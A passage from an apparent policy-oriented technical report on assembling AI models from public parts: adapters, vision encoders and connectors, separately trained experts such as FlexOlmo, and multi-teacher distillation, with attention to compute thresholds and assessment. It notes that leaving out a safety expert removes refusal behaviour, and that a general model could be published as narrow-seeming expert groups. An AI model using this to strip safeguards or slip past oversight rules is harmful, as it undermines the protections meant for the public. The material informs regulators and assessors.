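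Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a reason why such small adapters are enough. In reinforcement learning of this kind, each attempt provides about one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, training provides at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million numbers, more than enough to hold that information, and in the company's experiments such adapters did as well as training every weight. The training can also be cheap. *Tina* reports a reasoning gain of more than 20% from adapters on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) puts the cost at about $9.

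### Unlocking an ability and teaching a new one

Twenty-six bytes can hold a few words of text but not a method for solving word problems, so the base model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mostly change the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view after matching a fully trained model with an adapter less than 0.5% of its size.

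An adapter needs more capacity to teach a model something new than to bring out abilities the model already has. Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters learn less efficiently once a supervised dataset exceeds their capacity. File size therefore limits how much new material an adapter can teach, but not how much it can improve the model's use of existing abilities. For example, an adapter that only makes a model answer in rhyme may be a million times larger than one that greatly improves its mathematics.

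*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the unlocking directly. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. This may also explain part of the recycling study's result. Merging 30 adapters, with a separate coefficient for each adapter in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 224 main matrices, gives up to 6,720 numbers to tune. Tuning them recovered 97% of the new adapter's gain, and perhaps much of that came from the base model rather than from the training in other people's adapters. Liu and colleagues tried random values only alongside the new adapter, so their experiments can't show how much came from each.

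*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether training unlocks a capability the model already had or teaches it a new one. The method counts the bits needed to encode the training answers one by one as the model learns, then subtracts the bits needed to encode them with the trained model. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no answers and the model starts by guessing, which takes one bit per answer. The difference is about three bits if the model gets everything right after three examples, and about 600 if it needs 600 examples. If the answers are random, the model never improves and the difference is near zero.

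In experiments on several model families, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that unlocking an ability takes orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching one to a comparable level. An assessor can't calculate the amount from a finished adapter alone, because it depends on the course of training, but can fine-tune the base model on a few examples and see how quickly the ability appears. If a handful of examples is enough, blocking the adapter achieves little, because anyone with the base model can make another. If the ability appears only after long training on data that few people have, the adapter makes a large marginal contribution.

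## How are open vision encoders joined to open language models?

Developers routinely join a vision encoder to a language model by training a small network, the connector, to turn the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take as input. This works even though the two models rarely share a base model, which merging models and stacking adapters both require, and their vectors usually differ in length. The resulting vision-language model answers questions about images in text. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues note in *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026) that almost every competitive vision-language model follows the same template.

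### From pixels to words

Shapourian and colleagues at Zyphra joined the image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL to their company's own Zamba2 language models. Suppose someone gives the finished model a photograph of a receipt, 560 pixels wide and 420 high, and asks for the total.

1. The software cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector. Patches influence one another inside the encoder, so the vector for half a digit can reflect the other half in the next patch.
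3. The connector, which has only two layers, combines each two-by-two block of vectors into one and gives it the same length as the language model's word vectors. That leaves 300 vectors.
4. A language model normally starts by looking up a vector for each token of text. Here the software places the 300 image vectors among the vectors for the question, and the language model processes the whole sequence as usual and writes an answer.

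The image vectors only have to be similar enough to word vectors for the language model to use them, without matching the vector of any real word.

The simplest connector is a single matrix W. If g is the encoder and X the image, then

Z = g(X) and H = WZ,

where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the vectors that enter the language model. With encoder vectors of 1,024 numbers and word vectors of 4,096, W holds about 4.2 million numbers, less than 0.1% of a language model with seven billion weights. Each encoder has its own number and length of vectors, as *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) points out, so a developer who changes the encoder has to make a new connector but can keep the language model.

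### The recipes of 2023

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) kept both networks frozen, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only the connector. The connector had 188 million weights, including 32 "query" vectors that draw information out of the encoder, and it reduced the encoder's output from 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768. The team at Salesforce trained it first with the encoder alone, on matching images to captions and writing captions, and then with the language model attached. Training used 129 million images and, for the largest version, took less than nine days on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs (Nvidia processors), or at most about 3,500 GPU-hours. That version answered 65.0% of the questions in VQAv2, a standard test about photographs, compared with 56.3% for DeepMind's Flamingo, which had 54 times as many trained weights.

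LLaVA took much less compute to train. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined the CLIP encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, through a single matrix. In the first stage they froze both networks and trained only the matrix on 595,000 images with captions, which took four hours on eight A100s. In the second stage they kept the encoder frozen and trained the matrix and the language model together for ten hours on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. The two stages took 112 GPU-hours in total, but the team also relied on a closed model, text-only GPT-4, to write the instruction examples from captions and lists of object positions.

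Most of LLaVA's usefulness came from the second stage. Liu and colleagues asked 90 questions about 30 images and had GPT-4 grade LLaVA's answers against its own, which it had based on written descriptions of the images. LLaVA scored 21.5% of GPT-4's grade without the second stage and 85.1% with it. The test is small and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but the gap is very large. So making a good assistant required changing the language model as well as building a working connector.

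### How much the connector has to learn

In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) studied the first stage separately. They trained connectors on different shares of a standard set of 558,000 captioned images, then trained every model on the same 665,000 examples in the second stage. The first 10 to 20% of the captioned images produced most of the benefit, and scores stopped rising at 30 to 40%.

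They then computed a connector without any captions or training. The method, PORTAL, needs only some unlabeled images (1,024 were enough) and the language model's table of word vectors. For each of the two sets of vectors it finds the mean μ, the 512 directions V in which the vectors vary most, and the spread σ along each direction. With s for the image side and t for the text side, the connector maps an image vector x to Wx + b, where

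W = V_t diag(σ_t/σ_s) V_sᵀ and b = μ_t − Wμ_s.

PORTAL matches the direction in which image vectors vary most with the direction in which word vectors vary most, then matches the second-most variable directions, and so on, rescaling the image vectors along each one. If image vectors have a spread of 2 along their most variable direction and word vectors have a spread of 0.5 along theirs, PORTAL multiplies the image values along that direction by 0.25. It uses no information about which images go with which words.

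After the shared second stage, models that started with PORTAL scored 96% to 106% as high as those that started with a trained connector, across seven pairs of encoder and language model. In the two pairs where PORTAL fell clearly short, most of the gap was in reading text and charts. Even models that started with a random connector reached 82.5% to about 100% of the trained-connector score. The connector therefore needs very little training of its own, and the model must learn most of the link between images and words during the second stage, when the language model trains too.

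Connectors also behave like whole models when averaged. Gröger and colleagues averaged the weights of two connectors that had started from the same random weights and trained on different images, and the result did better than either. Averaging two that had started from different random weights cut a caption-quality score from about 80 to 0.7.

### A fully documented build

*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), by a group of community contributors, comes with its data, training code and weights. The encoder is RICE-ViT, which its developers trained on 450 million images. A two-layer connector joins it to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. Training has three stages:

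| Stage | What trains | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Connector only | 558,000 captioned images |
| Knowledge | All weights | 85 million captioned images |
| Instruction | All weights | 22 million examples, plus a public dataset called FineVision |

The reported budget is $16,000. The knowledge stage alone took 3.7 days on 128 A800 GPUs, or about 11,400 GPU-hours, so even if the budget covered nothing else, it allowed at most $1.41 per GPU-hour. It almost certainly excludes training RICE-ViT and Qwen3 and captioning 85 million images with another model, but anyone repeating the build can download both models and the captions. At the same hourly price, the original LLaVA's 112 GPU-hours would cost about $160.

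The version with eight billion weights beat Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 benchmarks. It scored 95.0 to Qwen's 94.9 on questions about scanned documents, 69.6 to 68.6 on MathVista (mathematics with pictures), 55.4 to 51.3 on MMMU (college-level questions) and 25.6 to 22.4 on MathVision (competition mathematics). Part of that lead could come from the newer language model, so the contributors also built a smaller version on the same language model as the Qwen model it was compared with. The smaller version scored higher on 17 of the 27 benchmarks.

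Zyphra trained its 2026 models in a similar way, using 230 million tokens for the connector and then about 50 billion for all the weights. The largest did well on documents and counting but scored only 43.8 on MMMU, where the best model of similar size in the comparison scored 58.0. Shapourian and colleagues link the weak multi-step reasoning to their decision to leave out reinforcement learning.

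### What each part contributes

The LLaVA-OneVision contributors also tested different encoders with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same training data. The table gives average scores.

| Encoder | Image size (pixels) | Text and documents | General images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 336 | 52.3 | 67.6 |
| RICE-ViT | 336 | 56.2 | 70.5 |
| RICE-ViT | 560 | 61.1 | 70.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 560 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
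| Encoder taken from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 560 | 62.9 | 72.5 |
| RICE-ViT taken from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 560 | 64.8 | 73.4 |

A better encoder mostly improved the model's ability to read text in images. Between the first row and the last, the score for text and documents rose by 12.5 points and the score for general images by 5.8, while the score on a test of whether an object is present in a picture changed by only 0.2. Much of the improvement in reading came from using larger images. The best two encoders were taken from finished vision-language models, where they had already been trained together with a language model. Every open-weight release of such a model therefore also supplies a strong encoder that later models can use.

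Shapourian and colleagues report an encoder effect of similar size. The score on six tests, most of them about documents and diagrams, rose from 61.9 with CLIP to 73.1 with Qwen's encoder. But the same report also gives 54.8 for what appears to be the same encoder and language model with the same training, without explaining the difference, so the LLaVA-OneVision comparison is safer to rely on.

Changing the language model usually affects performance more than changing the vision encoder. In experiments by Gröger and colleagues, replacing a Qwen model of half a billion weights with one of seven billion raised the average over 16 benchmarks from 37.6 to 52.6, with the same encoder and data. Replacing CLIP with the newer SigLIP encoder, on a Vicuna model, raised the average only from 48.0 to 49.0. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. With the smaller of their two encoders, switching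 the language model from OPT to FlanT5, a model of about the same size trained to follow instructions, raised the VQAv2 score from 49.7 to 62.3. Keeping OPT and switching to the larger encoder raised it only to 52.3.

The benefit of a larger language model also depends on the kind of question. When Shapourian and colleagues replaced a Llama model of one billion weights with one of eight billion, the score on science diagrams rose from 64.5 to 83.5, but the score for reading text in photographs rose only from 65.9 to 72.8. Explaining a food web takes knowledge that is mostly in the language model, while reading a street sign depends more on the encoder.

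Developers have also tried leaving the encoder out. Fuyu sends image patches to the language model through one linear layer, and the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) reports that it performs substantially worse than models with a pretrained encoder. However, some questions about images can be answered without the image. On the ScienceQA questions that came with a picture, GPT-4 got 70.8% right from the text alone, while LLaVA, after training on that benchmark, scored 88.0%. The 17-point difference doesn't measure the encoder's contribution exactly, because GPT-4 was a much stronger language model than LLaVA's Vicuna. But GPT-4's result shows that a high score on a visual benchmark can come largely from the language model.

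There is less evidence on what a language model loses. The second stage changes its weights, and according to the survey, developers seldom test vision-language models on text-only benchmarks. A joined model might therefore handle more kinds of tasks than the original language model but be somewhat worse at the original ones.

### Merging in a reasoning model

The language part of a vision-language model is a fine-tuned version of a text-only base model, so people can merge it with other fine-tuned versions of that base. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added mathematical reasoning this way in *Bring Reason to Vision*. They left the encoder and connector unchanged and applied task arithmetic to the language part, weighting its own task vector by 0.9 and that of a text-only mathematics model by 0.1.

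Merging a later LLaVA model with a mathematics model called Dart-Math raised the score on MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, from 20.1 to 23.6. The score rose from 25.9 to 32.0 on versions that put most of the information in the text, but only from 16.0 to 17.4 on versions that put the whole problem in the picture. On MathVista's general visual questions, the score fell from 51.7 to 49.8. The merge seems to have improved the model's reasoning but not its perception. This fits another of the team's findings, that perception depends mainly on the early layers and mathematical reasoning on the middle and late ones.

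Two other vision-language models gained about a point or less on most tests, and one of them scored lower on MathVision with every mathematics model the team tried.

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, got much larger gains by being more selective about what they added. Let V be the language part of the vision-language model, B a text-only model before reinforcement learning and R the same model afterwards. Then

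R − V = (B − V) + (R − B).

Ji and colleagues made R by training B with reinforcement learning on text-only mathematics problems for at most 150 steps. Only R − B contains what the model learned from this training. Ordinary merging mixes it with B − V, a difference that existed before the training. Ji and colleagues split R − B into separate directions in each weight matrix, kept only the strongest one and enlarged it to the size of the full update. They then multiplied both B − V and this simplified update by 0.05 and added them to V. The table shows scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B.

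| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary merge | Selective merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 75.0 | 76.7 | 81.0 |
| MathVerse | 42.0 | 45.3 | 52.0 |
| MathVision | 37.5 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| DynaMath | 65.0 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| MMStar (general visual questions) | 54.8 | 55.9 | 59.7 |

When the team used random directions of the same size instead, the MathVista score fell to about 74, slightly below the original model's. This merge therefore depended on what the other model had learned, whereas random numbers worked almost as well in the merges of public adapters. The gains were smaller on two older models, up to 5.7 points on one and 2.8 on the other, and one score fell slightly.

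A stranger could repeat this without training on images, but would need both B and R. Companies that publish a reasoning model don't always publish the version from before reinforcement learning, though a developer who planned the split could make sure both were available. The part of the update that Ji and colleagues kept would fit in a rank-1 adapter. An assessor who received such an adapter for a text-only mathematics model would have little reason to test it on images. *VOLD* (2025) instead transfers reasoning from a text-only teacher by distillation.

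### Sound and robot actions

Developers can add audio input the same way, using an audio encoder instead of an image encoder. A model that controls a robot also needs a component that outputs movements. SmolVLA, one of the models in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026), has a SigLIP encoder, a connector that produces 64 image vectors, a small language model and a 100-million-weight "action expert" that predicts the robot's next movements. The researchers replaced its encoder with others and trained only a thin connector.

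Frozen encoders work less well for robot control than they did for LLaVA. *VLM4VLA* (2026) turned several vision-language models into robot controllers, with and without training the encoder. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, freezing the encoder cut the success rate on the Simpler simulated test from 46.8% to 25.5%. A possible reason is that the encoder's original training images looked too different from the scenes a robot faces. Someone assembling a robot controller from public parts would then have to retrain the encoder on robot data as well.

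### The part a rule would have to catch

Joining lets a text-only model do a whole class of new tasks, such as reading scanned forms or counting objects in a photograph. This would be a large change under a threshold based on breadth. The language model supplies the reasoning and most of the knowledge, and joining takes very little compute. Training Zyphra's seven-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly a five-hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁷ cap that Aguirre proposes. The joined model would fall below a compute threshold unless the threshold also counted the training of the parts, or the parts were already very large.

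Restricting connectors would achieve almost nothing, since anyone can compute a usable one from a thousand photographs. Restricting encoders could withhold improvements, mainly in reading documents, but it would not stop people from adding vision, because CLIP, SigLIP 2 and the encoders inside open vision-language models are already public. That leaves the language model as the part to control. A text-only test before its release would miss the abilities it gains when someone attaches an encoder. An assessor could attach a public encoder first and test the pair. At LLaVA's scale, attaching the encoder takes 14 hours on eight GPUs.

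## Can expert modules trained apart be assembled into one model?

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, several expert modules replace the single feed-forward network. For a token with vector x, the router gives expert i the score sᵢ = rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is a vector that belongs to that expert. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores and returns

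y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and both sums cover only the selected experts. If three experts score 2, 1 and −1 and k is 2, the layer skips the third and returns 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). This happens for every token in every layer, so one sentence can pass through many different experts.

Experts keep their own weights, so they can't cancel each other out as averaged models can. But developers normally train the router and all the experts together. An expert trained separately has no matching entry rᵢ in the router, and its output may not suit the layers around it.

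### Copy, train apart, then train together

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta (2024) dealt with this in *Branch-Train-MiX* by adding a final round of joint training. They made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics (201 billion tokens), one on code (210 billion) and one on Wikipedia (42 billion). They then combined the copies with the original model, keeping the four feed-forward networks as separate experts and averaging all the other weights. Finally, they trained the combined model for another 80 billion tokens on data drawn from all the experts' training sets.

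The average score rose from 40.7 for the original Llama to 47.9, while one ordinary model trained on the same data reached 44.5. The specialists had forgotten a lot. The mathematics copy, for example, fell from 58.5 to 37.1 on a trivia test. But the combined model scored higher than the original on general knowledge. Freezing the experts during the joint stage hardly changed the results, so that stage mostly adjusted the router and the averaged attention weights. The joint stage still took 23% of the compute and used every specialist's training data, which someone who downloads published copies would seldom have.

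*MixtureKit* (2025) automates the assembly. A user lists the Hugging Face names of a base model and its specialized versions, and the program combines them.

The router may need only a little training. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) ran whole specialist models in parallel and trained a router for 500 steps on mixed data to weight their outputs. With three specialists of 410 million parameters each, the combination had 7.7% lower prediction error than the best specialist. Weighting the outputs equally instead gave 1.2% higher error than the best specialist. The specialists had to start from identical parameters, and routing was less reliable even when they started from different checkpoints of the same training run. Across six experiments, the gain grew with how far the specialists had moved from the base model. Kumaresan fitted a line to this relationship, but it is only a rough guide, since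 it predicts a gain of about 10% for the three-specialist case, where the measured gain was 7.7%.

### FlexOlmo's shared anchor

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, needs no joint training. It is meant for organizations such as hospitals, which have useful data that they can't share. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, describe the procedure:

1. A coordinator trains a public model on open data and publishes it. Theirs had seven billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, which took 512 H100 GPUs three days.
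2. Each contributor builds a small mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward networks. One copy, the anchor, stays frozen, and so does the attention. The contributor trains only the other copy, on 50 billion tokens of private data.
3. The contributor also makes a router entry. An existing text-embedding model turns 1,000 of the contributor's documents into vectors, and their average is the starting value of rᵢ. Training then adjusts rᵢ along with the expert, while the anchor's entry r₀ stays frozen.
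4. Anyone can then assemble the full model by placing the experts side by side and stacking their router entries. To remove an expert, they delete it and its entry.

The frozen entry r₀ makes the scores comparable because every contributor uses the same one, training rᵢ so that rᵢ · x exceeds r₀ · x on suitable text. But a news expert is trained only to outscore r₀, not a poetry expert, so it might score too high on poems. To prevent this, the team adds a negative constant to each new expert's score, which restricts the expert to text that closely resembles its own data.

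They first tested the method with four experts: the public one, mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Specialists merged by averaging weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with joint training on public data only | 40.0 |
| Specialists' outputs averaged, weighted by fit to the input | 43.4 |
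| FlexOlmo without the anchor during expert training | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
| One mixture trained on all the data, same compute | 46.3 |
| One mixture trained on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

Training against the anchor made the largest difference. Without it, the assembled model scored less than two points above the public one. Tuning the router after assembly, an optional step that uses public documents chosen to resemble each contributor's data, added only 1.1 points.

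The full FlexOlmo has eight experts, including added ones for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit. The router selects four experts for each token, so 20 billion of the model's 37 billion weights are active for any token. The table compares it with whichever specialist did best on each test.

| Test | Public model | Best specialist | FlexOlmo | FlexOlmo with router tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
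| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

A single assembled model comes close to the specialists in mathematics and code, and beats all of them on tests that draw on several fields. The paper reports an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but the gain calculated from the averages in the table is 24%.

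The public model could barely do mathematics or write code, which left a lot of room for improvement. Another test started from a stronger model, an OLMo 2 checkpoint trained on four trillion tokens. Adding mathematics and code experts raised its average score from 43.1 to 52.8, while ordinary continued training with the same compute reached 49.8. The assembled version takes 2.5 times as much computation to run.

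### Reusing the published experts

Ai2 put FlexOlmo on Hugging Face, where Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), a group in Denmark, used it to build *FlexMoRE*. They subtracted the public expert's weights from those of each of the six available specialist experts (the educational-text expert was not available) and kept only the strongest directions of each difference. This turned the experts into low-rank adapters without any training. The whole model shrank from 33.3 to 10.8 billion weights, and its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2.

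The improvement may not be real, because the team chose each adapter's rank using one of the six test groups in the average. They also left out the dedicated mathematics and coding tests, where FlexOlmo's experts had helped most. Only the mathematics expert got worse when compressed, even at the highest rank they considered useful. Still, their work shows that outsiders can take these experts apart and republish them as much smaller files.

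In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. They started from a chat model with seven billion weights and added four experts one at a time.

| Experts | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
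| + mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 38.9 |
| + code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 42.3 |
| + tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 46.5 |
| + safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |

Each expert adds its own ability and mostly leaves the others intact, although the score for ordinary chat, which counts towards the overall score, fell from 48.9 to 38.7. A single model retrained on everything, with the compute-intensive middle stage of training included, scored 50.5 overall. Averaging the weights of specialists that had gone through that stage produced a nearly useless model, which scored 6.5.

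The safety expert makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Someone can remove this safeguard without fine-tuning by leaving the expert out when assembling the model. The model then performs nearly as well at mathematics, code and tool use, but its safety score falls from 94.0 to 74.9.

Post-training also made assembly harder. When Morrison and colleagues froze all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own task, compared with 46.4 when they also trained the embedding and output layers. Reinforcement learning required changing the attention layers too. The team therefore had to average the experts' shared layers afterwards and train a router on examples from every field, though 5% of the instruction data was enough. Developers working independently would need to supply such examples or find substitutes. They would also have to keep using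 the same anchor, because replacing it means retraining every expert.

### Groups of experts that form during pretraining

FlexOlmo's designers chose the fields in advance. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead trains a single mixture in which specialized groups form without labels. The model has 14 billion weights and 128 experts in each layer. Ordinary training lets each token go to any expert, but EMO's router first picks a pool of experts for the whole document, those with the highest average scores across its tokens, and every token must use experts from that pool. Documents usually stick to one subject, so experts that often share a pool come to specialize in the same subjects. The pool's size varies at random during training so that groups of different sizes will work later.

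Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by the experts they used. EMO's clusters matched subjects such as health or US politics, while those of an otherwise identical standard model matched word types such as prepositions. With all its experts, EMO scored slightly below the standard model on four of five groups of tests and slightly above it on the other.

The team then kept only the experts most relevant to one subject and deleted the rest. EMO lost about one percentage point on that subject with a quarter of its experts and about three with an eighth. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points at the same sizes. Finding the right experts took very little data, sometimes a single test prompt with a few worked examples. On questions that fit no one subject, small groups of EMO's experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, which suggests that the groups are narrow.

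Wang and colleagues propose that developers could switch off risky groups of experts, such as those for biomedical knowledge, or provide them only under certain conditions. However, their main tests measure how well a model does on the subject whose experts they kept. A safety case would need a measure of how well the model still does on biology after someone deletes its biology experts. FlexOlmo offers a little evidence, since removing its news expert made its news writing worse and hardly affected other tasks.

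The same property would make it easy to split a model deliberately. A developer could train a general model the way EMO was trained and publish it as a series of expert groups divided by subject, each of which would run on its own and appear narrow. If the groups together included every expert and its router entry, anyone could recover the general model exactly, without further training, by putting the experts back in their original places. Groups that had been modified separately would fit together less well. When the EMO team fine-tuned a group of 32 experts and put it back, the full model improved, but not to the level of the fine-tuned group alone.

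### What an assessor sees in an expert file

One FlexOlmo expert contains 4.3 billion weights but no attention layers and no way to read or write text, so it does nothing by itself. Training it took at most about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate, roughly a twelfth of what the public model took. It would fall well below a compute threshold that counts only the operations used to train the expert file.

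Test scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues report that without the public expert, all seven specialists average between 29.5 and 41.8, below the public model's 42.4. An assessor relying on those scores would conclude that none of the specialists adds anything to what is already public. Pirchert and colleagues tested the experts together with the anchor, as the contributors had trained them, and the news expert scored 53.9 on academic subjects, compared with 36.4 when tested alone.

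A published anchor also makes it harder to tell coordination from coincidence. Contributors need the same public model and instructions, but they don't need to contact one another or know what anyone else is training, so a regulator might find no agreement between them. The files still show a common design, because each one fits a particular anchor and is useless without it. That makes them easier to trace than ordinary merged models, and closer to the export-law category of parts specially designed for a controlled product.

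Assembling separately trained experts into one model is technically possible but not yet an established practice. One team trained all of FlexOlmo's experts and only simulated separate owners. Real contributors might use poor data, depart from the instructions or choose different anchors, and any of these could make the experts fit together badly.

Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) promises data owners that they can deactivate their data at any time, but they can't do so in copies of an expert that others have already downloaded.

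Because FlexOlmo's experts need no joint training, an assessor can combine a new one with the anchor and all the other published experts and test the result immediately. This test covers only the experts published so far. Assessing a new anchor is harder, since the relevant experts don't exist yet. The assessor could train a trial expert on data from a field of concern, such as virology, and measure how much it improves the anchor's performance in that field. The anchor is also the only part that a rule against publishing general models would clearly cover, since it is a complete language model trained on a broad range of web text.

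## Can several narrow models be distilled into one general student?

Unlike FlexOlmo's experts, which need their anchor, a student made by distillation is an ordinary model that runs without its teachers.

In the simplest version, offline distillation, each teacher answers a set of questions and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers. The student can also learn from the probabilities a teacher gives to every possible next token before picking one. For example, a teacher that wrote "Canberra" may have given it 80% and "Sydney" 10%, and the student can learn from both numbers.

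A student trained this way sees only text that its teachers wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation tries to fix this by training the student on its own answers. With several teachers it works like this:

1. The developer collects questions and labels each with a domain, such as mathematics or coding.
2. The student answers a question.
3. The label picks the teacher. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next, given what the student has written so far.
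4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teachers don't change.

The usual measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the loss at one position is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)),

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while the teacher gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is

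0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.23.

If training moves the student to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.05.

### Use by developers in 2026

Several developers now finish their models this way. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion weights that learned from twelve teachers for subjects such as mathematics, web search, coding and safety. Upstage trained the student only on the loss above, with no extra reward for right answers. It accepted that the student would probably not surpass its teachers, because the training only aimed to match them.

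Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven teachers into a student with 314 billion weights. It compared the student's and teacher's probabilities only for the token the student had written, rather than for the whole vocabulary. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, used five teachers. The team first fine-tuned the student on the teachers' answers. During the on-policy stage, it ignored the rest of a student's answer once the student's and teacher's most likely tokens had stopped matching, because a teacher's probabilities become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

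The main evaluations of Motif 3 and KAT-Coder-V2.5 compare the finished models with competitors rather than with their specialist teachers, so they don't measure how much of each teacher's skill the finished model retained.

### Six specialists that had drifted from their base

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Branch and Consolidate*. Their student was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that Kuaishou had trained further. They made six specialists from it, one each for following instructions, visual perception, multi-step business tasks with tools, business understanding, general reasoning and reasoning in one field. Large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning made each specialist substantially different from the student.

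They measured the drift by comparing the student's 32 most likely next tokens with each specialist's, at each position in the student's answers. The student shared 85.5% of these tokens with the perception specialist but only 68.8% with the general reasoning specialist.

Their recipe has five parts:

1. Average the weights of the student and all six specialists, and start training from the result.
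2. Choose questions that the specialist gets right and the original student gets wrong. Later in training, bring back questions the student still fails.
3. Give every specialist equal weight in the loss, however long its answers are.
4. Use a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher, on questions the original student could already answer, so that training doesn't erase old abilities.
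5. Find any ability that still lags, average its specialist into the student again, and train for ten more updates.

The best earlier method came from *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). It also starts from an average, then adds more of a specialist's task vector whenever the student lags in that domain. Liang and colleagues compared the methods on their own six specialists and on five public ones, built on a small Qwen3 model, that Kim's team had used. The table shows what share of the specialists' average gain over the student each method recovered.

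| Method | Six Kuaishou specialists (%) | Five public-data specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| TIES, the best weight merge | 42.3 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' correct answers | 10.7 | not tested |
| Offline distillation with probabilities | 24.2 | 51.8 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 79.8 | 94.1 |
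| New recipe without the fifth step | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| New recipe in full | 97.0 | 97.5 |

The finished student scored at least 98.9% as high as each of the six specialists in that specialist's domain, and beat the perception specialist. Training took 585 GPU-hours, or about 18 hours on 32 H100s.

The percentages in the first column are shares of a small gain, however. The student started at an average of 70.1, and the specialists averaged 73.7 in their own domains, so recovering 97.0% of the gain rather than 79.8% adds only about 0.6 points. Four of the six abilities were also measured with internal tests that the team does not disclose.

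The second column is more informative about adding new skills, because those specialists had raised the average from 44.1 to 71.0. On a simulated telephone-support test that requires tool use, the student's score rose from 5.3 to 69.3, slightly above the specialist's 66.7.

The frozen copy and the method of averaging the loss were the parts of the recipe that mattered most. Removing the frozen copy cut recovery before the fifth step from 91.3% to 60.8%. Averaging the loss over all tokens, which favors specialists with long answers, cut it to 60.7%. Starting from the original student instead of the average cut it to 71.4%.

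### Why drift makes specialists harder to combine

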